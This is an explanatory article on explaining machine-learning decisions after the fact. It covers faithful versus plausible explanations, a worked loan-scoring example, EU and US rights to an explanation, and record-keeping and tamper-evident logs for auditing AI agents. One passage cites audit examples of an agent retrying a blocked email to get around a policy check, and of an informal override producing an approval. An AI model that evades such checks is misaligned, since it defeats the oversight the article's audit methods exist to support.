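# Explaining a machine learning decision after the fact

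## What it means to explain a decision after the fact

An after-the-fact explanation of a machine learning decision, usually called a post-hoc explanation, is an account of one output that a separate procedure produces after the model has run. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan and the applicant complains three months later, someone has to work out what in the application led to the refusal. The model gives a score or a label but no reasons, so the reasons have to come from elsewhere, such as a second program that probes the model or a search through past cases.

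The use of "post-hoc" varies a little. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) applies it to any method that works on a trained model, and such a method may well run in the same second as the decision. The three months still matter, because the bank may have changed its model in the meantime. A *model version* is the exact set of parameters and surrounding code in use at a given moment. A *decision record* is everything the operator has stored about one decision: the input, output, model version, settings, any material the system retrieved, and the steps that people took.

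What counts as an explanation depends partly on who wants it. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik describes the people involved with a loan-risk system, including the applicant who is subject to the decision and the examiner who tests, audits or forensically investigates the system. He adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time, when that person lacks the elements that would explain the output. Handing over every parameter may therefore explain nothing. The engineers who build neural networks typically have all the parameters already, yet Zednik observes that they are often the first to call for better explanations.

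### Readable models and average behaviour

Some models need no separate explaining procedure, because one can explain a decision by showing the model's calculation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make the model or its predictions easier for people to understand. These constraints differ from field to field. They enter during training, when the learning procedure minimises the average prediction error plus a penalty for being hard to read. The result might be a short decision tree or a scoring sheet small enough to memorise.

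Rudin and colleagues think that builders choose opaque models far too readily. They see no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and they report that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data, meaning rows and columns of meaningful quantities such as age or number of past strokes. If they are right, a lender has little excuse for using an opaque model. But their argument is about which models to build, and replacing an opaque model would not explain the loan refusals it has already produced.

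Auditors of average behaviour compare, say, approval rates or error rates between groups across thousands of decisions. In Poché and colleagues' terms, they are asking a global question about the model's general behaviour, while the refused applicant is asking a local one about a single output. A good answer to the global question can leave the local one unanswered. Rudin and colleagues mention criminal justice, where typing errors in a model's inputs may have led to individuals spending extra years in prison, yet one wrong digit in one file barely changes an average. Likewise, an examiner can learn very little from a correct account of one refusal about whether the lender treats two groups alike.

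### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that are easily confused. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and it can be either one without the other.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's computation. Suppose a developer attaches a text generator to a classifier and trains the generator on explanations that people wrote for similar cases. The generator learns to write what a person would write, but nothing in its training ties the text to the classifier's computation, so the text can read well and still be false of the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge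 takes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it can have legal consequences.

Something close to this has happened with COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending that influences bail, parole and sentencing across the United States. On the account that Rudin and colleagues give, the news organisation ProPublica worked from an approximation to COMPAS, found that race was an important variable in the approximation, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race other than through age and criminal history. The conclusion was easy to believe, but it described the approximation. Rudin and colleagues add that the tool's real dependence on race remains unclear, so their complaint is about what the evidence could support and does not clear COMPAS. (Whether an approximate explanation can ever be good enough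 is a live dispute.)

A similar, older distinction is between explaining how a system reached an answer and explaining why the answer is a good one. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) takes this distinction from earlier work on explanation, which calls the first transparency and the second justification. A justification can be true and still be unfaithful to how the model decided. For example, a lender might truthfully say that heavily indebted borrowers often default, even though the model refused this borrower because of her postcode.

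Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they assess it through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and might capture different aspects of faithfulness. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) gives two widely used methods as examples of techniques that often yield plausible accounts without representing the model faithfully. One is LIME, which fits a simple model to an opaque model's behaviour around a single input. The other is attention, the weights by which a network combines parts of its input. Asking users whether they like an explanation does not test its faithfulness, because their answers measure plausibility.

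### What "similar" means

Many after-the-fact explanations account for a system's output by pointing to similar past cases. The collection of past cases is the *case store*. The explanation depends heavily on the *similarity measure*, the rule that scores how close two cases are.

The simplest such rule, Euclidean distance, works on the raw inputs. For two cases with features x₁, x₂ and so on, it takes the difference on each feature, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root:

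distance(x, x′) = √[(x₁ − x₁′)² + (x₂ − x₂′)² + …]

Cases are more alike when the distance between them is smaller. But this formula doesn't use the model, so two lenders with entirely different models but the same stored cases would retrieve the same neighbours for the same applicant. Poché and colleagues therefore describe distance on raw inputs as an analysis of the data more than of the model.

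One remedy is to measure distance between the model's representations of the inputs. A *representation* is the list of numbers that one of the model's layers computes from an input. For example, a network's last hidden layer, the one just before the output, might turn the twenty entries on an applicant's form into fifty numbers. Two applicants with different entries can end up with nearly the same fifty numbers. The same Euclidean formula measures the distance between these lists. Other measures compare gradients, which describe how the model's error on a case would change if each parameter changed slightly.

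Even a similarity measure that draws on the model can mislead the person who sees the result. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A viewer may think that colour made them similar when the model responds to shape. The viewer then has a false belief about the model, even though the retrieved case is appropriate.

### From rule traces to stored cases

Explaining a program's decisions is an older practice than the current kind of machine learning. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) that advised physicians on infectious diseases. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging aid. By 1973 a user could type RULE to see the rule under consideration, at first in the programming language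 LISP. The group realised that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a doctor, so they wrote a translator. Randall Davis, who joined soon afterwards, replaced the RULE command with WHY and added HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample session with MYCIN. MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN lists three facts it has already established about the organism, which is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then gives the rule it is applying, which says that if the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up to the goal that this conclusion serves. HOW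 moves down to how a fact was established. When the physician uses it to ask about the gram stain, MYCIN replies that the physician entered it at question 11.

MYCIN could give these answers because it built a "history tree" as it ran. Each node recorded a goal, how the program had tried to reach it, and whether each rule had succeeded or, if not, why it had failed. The program could also use the tree to answer questions after the consultation. If asked whether it had considered the bacterium *Bacteroides*, it could cite the rule it had used, the resulting certainty of 0.7 and the last question it had asked before reaching that conclusion. The tree would now be called a very detailed decision record, and an explanation that prints the rules that actually fired is more or less guaranteed to be faithful.

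MYCIN's explanations were not always satisfying. The retrospective finds that the system lacked "support knowledge", the medical links that would show why a rule's conclusion follows from its premises, so a doctor could learn that a rule had fired without learning why anyone should believe the rule. The same chapter lists acceptance and persuasion among the reasons for wanting explanations, along with understanding, debugging and education. A builder who wants to persuade has a motive to favour plausible explanations, so the tension between plausible and faithful explanations existed quite early, before people had settled on those terms.

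In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) put "fidelity" first in their list of requirements, meaning that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. They concluded that the explaining component must generate its text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems, not from passages a programmer wrote in advance, because those passages may no longer describe the system as it evolves.

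Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, describes "reconstructive" explanation, in which a separate process builds a plausible line of explanation that may differ from the program's line of reasoning. He argues that human experts do much the same, since they remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbooks and other knowledge. If the program's own strategy is too complicated for a user, the explainer may substitute an easier one. These explanations were more readable, but unlike a printout of the rules the program had fired, they were not guaranteed to match its reasoning. Most after-the-fact explanation of learned models is also reconstructive, because a neural network contains no rules to print.

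Case-based reasoning, which solves new problems using old, solved ones, offered another source of material. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Poché and colleagues summarise the standard cycle from Aamodt and Plaza (1994) in four steps: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise it where it does not fit, and retain whatever may help next time. Such a system can explain its answer by showing the case it retrieved, since it worked from that case.

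A trained neural network computes its output from its parameters, without looking anything up. Researchers had combined networks with case-based systems since 1989, but Keane and Kenny date the first true pairings for explanation to 1999. They call such a pair a twin-system. The network makes the prediction, and a separate case-based module, running on the same data, supplies similar cases to explain it. A description of what the network has learned, usually a set of weights on the input features, guides the module's search. In their example, a network predicts the price of a house, and the explanation consists of houses with very similar features and their known prices.

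Two groups reached the idea at about the same time. Shin and Park extracted feature weights from a network and used them to choose the cases. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, used the trained model itself to measure the distance between cases. For a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia, they looked for the training patients whose hidden-layer activations were closest to those of the patient whose prediction they were explaining. A few years later, Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, estimated which features mattered near a given case by varying that case and observing how the output changed, much as LIME later would.

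The evidence that these explanations work is limited. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers on true twin-systems, which described only 21 distinct systems. Fewer than five papers contained adequate tests with users. Poché and colleagues, writing four years later, are more optimistic and cite user studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. Those studies are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but they don't show whether the network's output had anything to do with the features that the chosen cases share.

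### A small loan example

The following example is invented, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand. A lender scores each applicant on two quantities. Income is in units of £10,000, and the debt ratio, the share of income that goes on repaying debts, is in units of ten percentage points. Version 1 of the lender's model computes

score = income − debt + 0.5

and approves the loan if the score is 0 or above. An applicant earns £30,000 and has a debt ratio of 40 per cent, which makes her (3.0, 4.0). Her score is 3.0 − 4.0 + 0.5 = −0.5, and version 1 refuses her.

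Some time later the lender retrains the model. Version 2 keeps the cut-off at 0 but computes

score = income − 1.2 × debt + 0.6

so that debt now weighs more heavily than income. Where two versions answer differently on the same input and nobody can say why, researchers speak of update opacity; here both formulas are in plain view.

The lender's case store holds five past loans.

| Case | Income | Debt ratio | What happened |
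|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 4.1 | defaulted |
| B | 2.6 | 3.9 | defaulted |
| C | 3.1 | 3.4 | repaid |
| D | 3.9 | 4.0 | repaid |
| E | 2.4 | 4.2 | defaulted |

Both versions of the model are readable by design, so anyone can check whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the formula. An applicant facing a real opaque model cannot do this. The last column records what each borrower did with the loan, not what either version of the model would have decided. The refused applicant has no entry there because she never received a loan.

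## Deciding what question the audit must answer

When the refused applicant asks why the model turned her down, she could mean at least five different things:

1. What happened when the system decided?
2. Which past cases resemble hers?
3. Which training data made the difference?
4. What change in her application would have changed the output?
5. Would the system decide the same way today?

Each of these questions needs its own evidence. An auditor who starts work without choosing among them may give the applicant a correct answer to a question she didn't ask.

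### The evidence for each question

The decision record is the evidence of what happened. For this applicant, it should show that version 1 gave her a score of −0.5. If the lender has since overwritten version 1, running her application through version 2 will not show how version 1 weighed income against debt, even though version 2 also refuses her, with a score of 3.0 − 4.8 + 0.6 = −1.2. Even a complete record will not reveal a data-entry mistake. If a clerk typed 40 per cent where the applicant had written 14, the record will show 4.0, and someone will have to check her original form to find the error.

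The auditor needs the case store and a stated similarity measure to find past cases that resemble hers. The nearest case by Euclidean distance on the raw inputs is Case A, whose borrower defaulted. This comparison may help the applicant judge whether the refusal was sensible, but it is not evidence that version 1 used Case A, because the formula does not use stored cases. The auditor also cannot use this store to check whether the lender treats similar applicants alike, because it contains no refusals.

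The question about training data is about where the formula came from. Would the applicant still have scored below 0 if the lender had trained version 1 without, say, Case A? The direct way to find out is to train the model again without that case and rerun her application. Training data attribution tries to estimate the result more cheaply. Resemblance is a poor substitute, since a borrower almost identical to her may have barely moved the model's weights while an unusual borrower far away moved them a lot. (The case store may not even be the data on which the lender trained the model.)

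To find a change that would have altered the output, the auditor needs version 1 itself, or its formula, to try out different inputs. The applicant's score would have reached 0 with an income of £35,000 instead of £30,000, or with a debt ratio of 35 per cent instead of 40. These two changes are the same size in the model's units, so the formula gives no grounds for calling either one *the* reason. Case C, in which a borrower with a similar income and less debt repaid, cannot be used to locate the model's cut-off because it shows only how one loan turned out.

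Whether the system would make the same decision today depends on version 2, and only the input comes from the old record. Version 2 refuses her, with a score of −1.2. It would also refuse her with an income of £35,000, because her score would be 3.5 − 4.8 + 0.6 = −0.7. So "you needed £5,000 more" is true of the original refusal but bad advice for a new application.

The question an audit must answer depends on what the person asking plans to do with the answer. An applicant who plans to reapply needs to know what would change the output of the model's current version. If she wants to contest the refusal, she needs to know what led to it. An engineer who suspects bad training data needs to examine that data. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, similarly distinguish between guidance for action, the actual reasons for a decision, and grounds for blame.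 They argue that post-hoc explanations often fail to provide any of the three, partly because a method's explanation of an output is not the only possible one.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The law decides part of this for the lender. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Babic and Cohen recount how scholars disagreed for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has now held that it does.

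In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. The company later told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, the opposite of what the profile behind the refusal had shown.

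The Vienna court hearing CK's case appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she got on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The company would also have to list scores produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

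The CJEU instead held that CK can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to qualify. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company must provide it however complex the system is. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. For the loan applicant, the sentence about £35,000 might be such an explanation.

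In terms of the five questions, the ruling requires an account of what happened, which can be a counterfactual explanation. It does not require producing similar cases or tracing the decision to training data.

By "actually applied", the CJEU meant that the account must be faithful. If the Vienna court establishes the mismatch between the two results, the company must explain how it reached the profile that counted against CK, and explaining the "equal weighting" score would not be enough. The harder problem is how a court should recognise a faithful explanation when it has to be short. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that people can often assess whether a decision was justified from an explanation that tracks the system's behaviour without being true to its inner workings. The ruling gives no test of whether such an explanation meets its standard.

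The ruling also does not discuss a model that has changed since the decision. The phrase "actually applied" most naturally refers to the old version, version 1. If the lender explained version 2 to our applicant, it would be describing a procedure it never applied to her. On this reading, a lender that discards version 1 makes its duty harder to meet, though the ruling does not expressly require lenders to keep old models. It also does not oblige the lender to say what version 2 would decide.

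Dun & Bradstreet had resisted disclosure by claiming trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also found that Austrian law conflicted with the GDPR by denying access, as a rule, when it would compromise a trade secret. So a judge may well check the explanation against the real formula while the applicant sees only part of the material.

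This right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can't necessarily avoid it by buying its scores from someone else. In its earlier SCHUFA ruling of 2023, the CJEU held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into or ending a contract, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

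### The AI Act's right and its dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, the *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, goes further in one respect, because the decision need not be fully automated. It applies when a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. AI Tech Connect notes in its overview that Annex III includes creditworthiness assessment. Article 86 therefore seems to cover a loan officer's decision to refuse a loan after reading the model's score.

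Under Article 86, the deployer owes the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The question is again what happened, with more attention to the human steps. The article doesn't require a counterfactual, similar cases or training data, and it has no equivalent of the CJEU's "actually applied". Faithfulness is arguably implied, since an account of the wrong elements doesn't explain the decision taken. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, insists that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which an invented explanation would make difficult. An AlgoSoc opinion piece predicts that the practical effect will be limited, because Article 86 is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk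 systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems shortly before they were due to apply. For Annex III systems, they now apply from 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the general date of 2 August 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms for the Act as a whole.

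The right to an explanation has formally applied since August, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk will not apply for another fourteen months. It is unclear how much an applicant can do with the right in the meantime. Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when they use such a system, is also postponed, so she may not know she has anything to ask about.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Read literally, this rule would take a bank's existing model outside Article 86 as well. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change of design. Version 2 of the loan model differs from version 1 in only two numbers.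 The recital on this rule extends the grace period for as long as the design "remains unchanged", and it does not mention retraining. Even if retraining does count, Article 111(2) determines only whether the Act applies to the changed system, not how to explain what the previous version did.

### The AI Act's record-keeping duties

The Act's record-keeping duties were postponed, so the right to an explanation took effect sixteen months before the duty to keep the logs that would support it. The European Commission's *Article 12*, in its wording from before the Omnibus, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications and to monitoring the system in use. Article 12 also lists minimum contents for certain biometric systems, such as the time of each use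 and the input data that led to a match, but it has no such list for credit models. A lender's log could therefore meet Article 12's requirements and still lack something an auditor needs to reconstruct one refusal.

Article 19, also in its earlier wording, requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers that are financial institutions keep them as part of their documentation under financial services law. Flux Point Studios, a vendor, reports the same six-month minimum for deployers and a ten-year period for a system's documentation. An applicant who complains after three months is within the minimum. If she complains after a year, the log of her case may have been lawfully deleted, even if the system's documentation still exists. An auditor would then know how the system was supposed to work but not what it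 did in her case.

These articles preserve evidence about what happened, and a log of modifications may at least show that the model has changed since. None of them supplies similar cases or training data attribution.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has a narrower rule for lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This duty is in the statute, so regulators cannot remove it by withdrawing guidance. The details are in Regulation B and its official commentary, described here as they stood in 2025. Anyone relying on them should check for later amendments.

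Under those provisions, a lender could not simply say that the applicant had failed to reach a qualifying score. It had to give the principal reasons, and these had to accurately describe the factors it had actually considered or scored. This required only limited faithfulness to the decision, because the lender could give a reason such as "debt ratio" without explaining how or why that factor counted against the applicant. It also did not have to say what change would have led to approval.

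The commentary also allowed lenders to pick the principal reasons in more than one way. A lender could compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who had scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. If those who narrowly passed version 1 had an average income of 3.6 and an average debt ratio of 3.9, the applicant's income is 0.6 below average and her debt ratio is only 0.1 above it, so income comes first. If the averages for all applicants were 3.2 and 3.0, her income is 0.2 below average and her debt ratio is 1.0 above it, so debt comes first. Both factors are in the formula, so either notice would be accurate, but they would point her towards different remedies.

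The reasons concern the refusal that the lender actually made, so they apply to the model version used to make it. Regulation B did not require a new statement when the model changed. For consumer credit, it required the lender to keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. That is much longer than the AI Act's six months, but Regulation B did not expressly mention keeping the model.

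## Recovering the record of the decision

Retention rules set how long a lender must keep its files, but they don't specify much of what a file must contain for someone to reconstruct a single decision. The loan model's decisions are about the easiest to reconstruct. An auditor can recompute the applicant's result of −0.5 by hand from her two figures, the formula for version 1 and the cut-off. A system built on a language model needs a much longer record because its output may also depend on documents it retrieved or on another program's reply. Even with that record, running the system again may not give the same output.

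### What the record has to contain

The operator should store the input twice, once as it arrived and once as the model received it. Suppose the applicant left the debt box blank and the lender's software filled in the average, 40 per cent. The model would have received (3.0, 4.0), exactly as if she had declared that figure herself. If the operator kept only the processed input, the record would not show that the refusal rested on a number she never gave. Keeping only the raw form might make it impossible to work out what the model received, because the lender may since have changed the software that filled in the blank.

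The record must also identify the settings and the model version, including the code that prepares the inputs and applies the cut-off. For a language model, the settings include the prompt (the instructions and other text it receives) and the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its random choices).

With AI agents, there is more to record. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a database or an email account. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records and replays agents' decisions. It gives a hypothetical example of two purchasing runs that both end in approval, so nobody could distinguish them by their output alone. In one run, the agent reads a current alert about the supplier, applies the valid purchasing policy, gets a reply from the budget system and sends its recommendation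 to an authorised manager. In the other, the alert is out of date, the budget system never replies, and an informal override produces the approval.

The same group tested what happens when the record omits the state of a tool. They planted 40 cases in which a tool had timed out but the record didn't show it, and a detector that compared only the recorded steps classed all 40 as harmless. A larger test included 90 cases in which the correct verdict was that the evidence was insufficient. The detector recognised none of them from the recorded steps alone. It recognised 60 when it also had the conditions of the replay, including the state of the tools, and all 90 when it had verification results as well. The researchers planted these faults themselves, so the results are little evidence of how often real records have such gaps.

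The record of a call needs to include what was sent and what came back. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent querying a database but omits the query and the results, so an auditor can't tell what the agent looked up or what data it received. The same problem arises when the record holds only a link to a web page the agent retrieved. If the page has since changed, the auditor will read a different text from the one the agent used.

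Human steps are easy to leave out of a log. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved the rewritten version. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from a second attempt to get around the policy. Pang and colleagues record an agent's recommendation and the action that carries it out as separate events, and link the action to the authority of whoever performed it. A lender could likewise record the model's score and the loan officer's refusal as separate entries.

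Keeping all these records reduces the privacy of the people they describe. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, but do not work out how to reconcile the two. Pang and colleagues allow a record to hold a protected reference to sensitive material instead of a copy, but the reference is useful only while the material still exists.

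### Why running it again may give a different answer

If the record is thin, an investigator can rerun the loan formula on the old input to recover its output. For agents, however, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) argues in *NovaFabric*, a technical report on his open-source recorder for agent runs, that a rerun is a new experiment and does not reproduce the old run.

Part of the reason is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the usual method as a weighted random draw, controlled by a setting called temperature. If the temperature is above zero, two runs can draw different tokens from identical probabilities. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so in theory the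 output is fixed.

Running a language model again on the same input may not reproduce its original output, because computers round numbers, and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that graphics processors split such sums among many parallel threads, and that the order in which they combine the parts can vary with scheduling and with the batch size, the number of requests processed together. Another user's request that arrives at the same moment can therefore change the rounding. This usually doesn't affect the text, but if two tokens are almost tied, the model may choose the other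 one and then generate the rest of the text from that different word.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batching on a model with half a billion parameters, further trained on school mathematics problems. The model answered 256 questions by greedy decoding, once singly and once in batches of 32. Between the two runs, 53.8 per cent of the answers differed in at least one token, although the model's choice flipped at only 197 of about 30,000 steps. A different token may still lead to the same final answer. In separate measurements of single steps, repeating a run under identical conditions never changed the chosen token. The variation is therefore not random in the ordinary sense, but an auditor would also need to know the batch size to reproduce it.

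They also found that batching altered the gap between the top two tokens' scores at about 55 per cent of steps with inputs of 256 tokens, but at none with inputs of 512 tokens. An operator who tested only the longer inputs would wrongly conclude that the system was reproducible.

Batching is one of several causes. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) kept the hardware the same and switched only between two 16-bit number formats, which changed the output for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy outputs across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The outputs varied, but the variation nearly vanished with 32-bit numbers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty likewise saw no flips in 32,640 steps at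 32 bits, which they estimated takes roughly twice the memory and computation. An operator could switch to 32 bits to make future decisions easier to reproduce, but this would not help with an old 16-bit decision, because rerunning it at 32 bits would itself change the format.

These percentages may not hold for the much larger models that companies rent, because Du and Khan's main tests used models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters.

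The loan applicant's score is half a point below the cut-off, so no rounding error will turn her refusal into an approval. But a language model makes hundreds of choices in a single answer, and if even one is a near-tie, a rounding error can change the answer.

Storing the seed may not be enough to reproduce a decision, because rounding can differ between runs and slightly change the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives the word "refuse" a probability of 0.5002, and the software picks that word whenever its random number is below the probability. The seed produces 0.5001, so the system refuses. If rounding on the second run makes the probability 0.5000, the same seed leads to another word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that such numerical differences matter mainly for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

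Operators who use a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's computers, control even less. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the same task three times on GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature. The overall success rate stayed close to 96 per cent, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. The applicant is asking about an individual output, which can vary between runs even when the average is stable.

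The provider may also replace the model. Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes that the parameters and routing of such models change without notice. His report presents no new experiments, so it does not establish how often this happens. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the auditor can't rerun it unless someone kept the old version.

A rerun that disagrees with the stored output is hard to interpret, because the record may be false, the model may have changed, or two tokens may have been almost equally probable. Agreement also proves little, since two quite different models can both refuse the same applicant. The output stored at the time is better evidence of what the system did. *NovaFabric* offers a more controlled rerun, which takes the tool results from the record instead of calling the tools again and stops with an error when the new run departs from the old one. This prevents a change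 in a database from being mistaken for a change in the model.

### Five conditions for a usable record

*Auditable Agents* sets out what an auditor needs in order to reach a defensible verdict on something an agent did. Nian and colleagues name five conditions and argue that each can fail while the others hold:

1. Action recoverability: the record shows what the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
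2. Lifecycle coverage: the record includes the surrounding phases, such as retries, fallbacks and approvals.
3. Policy checkability: the record contains the facts needed to decide whether the agent complied with a given rule.
4. Responsibility attribution: the auditor can follow the chain from the component that acted back to whoever started the task.
5. Evidence integrity: the auditor has grounds for believing that nobody has altered the record.

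Nian and colleagues pair each condition with measures. For actions, one measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and the other is the share of necessary fields that survive for the recorded actions. A log that lists every tool call but no arguments or results scores 100 per cent on the first and close to zero on the second. Coverage of phases is harder to measure, because a missing approval may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase but treat the problem as open.

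It can be hard to tell who is responsible for an action even when the action is clear. In one example, agent A hands a task to agent B, and B uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service, which returns sensitive data. If the log shows only B's call, the auditor will find the immediate cause but miss agent A's role in starting the task.

Their main formal result concerns rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval by the user". Checking a rule against a record has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If any field needed to check the rule is missing from every entry that could be relevant to it, the outcome is undecidable, however many other events the system has logged.

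Suppose the lender has a rule that a loan officer must approve every refusal with a score above −1. The applicant was refused with a score of −0.5, so the rule applies to her. To check whether the lender followed it, the auditor needs the score, the outcome and the name of the approving officer. If the lender's software has no field for the officer, the records will not show whether anyone approved her refusal, no matter how many entries they contain or how precise the scores are.

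The proof takes a few lines, because the definition already counts a rule as decidable only when the record contains every required field. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not deep. It matters because whoever designs the log also chooses, perhaps without noticing, which questions an auditor can answer years later. The result depends on listing the required fields sensibly. An auditor can tell that an applicant who scored −1.2 falls outside the lender's rule without knowing who approved the refusal.

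The result also doesn't cover many of the rules people care about most. For example, "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer" requires a judgement about meaning, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem. They also have not completed an audit of any deployed system under all five conditions.

### Making the record hard to alter

A lender that faces a complaint has a reason to alter its records. *Auditable Agents* ranks protection against this on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, the record is kept in something like an ordinary database table, where anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.

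At level 1, the record is append-only, which means users can add entries but not delete or reorder them. This protection depends on the system enforcing the restriction, because nothing in an entry would reveal that someone had bypassed it and changed the contents.

A hash-chained record, at level 2, makes such a change visible. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find two different pieces of data that give the same string. The chain works as follows:

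1. The system writes entry 1, "score −0.5, refused", and computes its hash.
2. It writes entry 2, puts the hash of entry 1 inside it, and computes the hash of the whole.
3. It puts that hash inside entry 3, and continues in the same way.

If someone changes −0.5 to −1.5, the hash of entry 1 no longer matches the copy stored in entry 2. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 2, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 3. Someone who controls the entire file could still recompute every later hash, so the chain protects best when somebody outside holds a copy of a recent hash.

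Level 3 adds digital signatures. The lender uses a secret key to sign each entry or batch of entries. Anyone with the matching public key, such as an auditor, can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this data, without trusting the lender's computers. An outsider cannot forge the signature, but the lender could write a new history and sign that. *NovaFabric* therefore combines the signature with a timestamp and an append-only log, and treats them as separate proofs.

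Signing an old record protects it only from then on, as Nian and colleagues point out. If the lender kept the refusal in an editable table for three months and signed it when the complaint arrived, the signature can't show whether anyone changed the record during those three months. No level of protection makes an entry true, so a signed and hash-chained record will still contain any mistake a clerk made when typing it.

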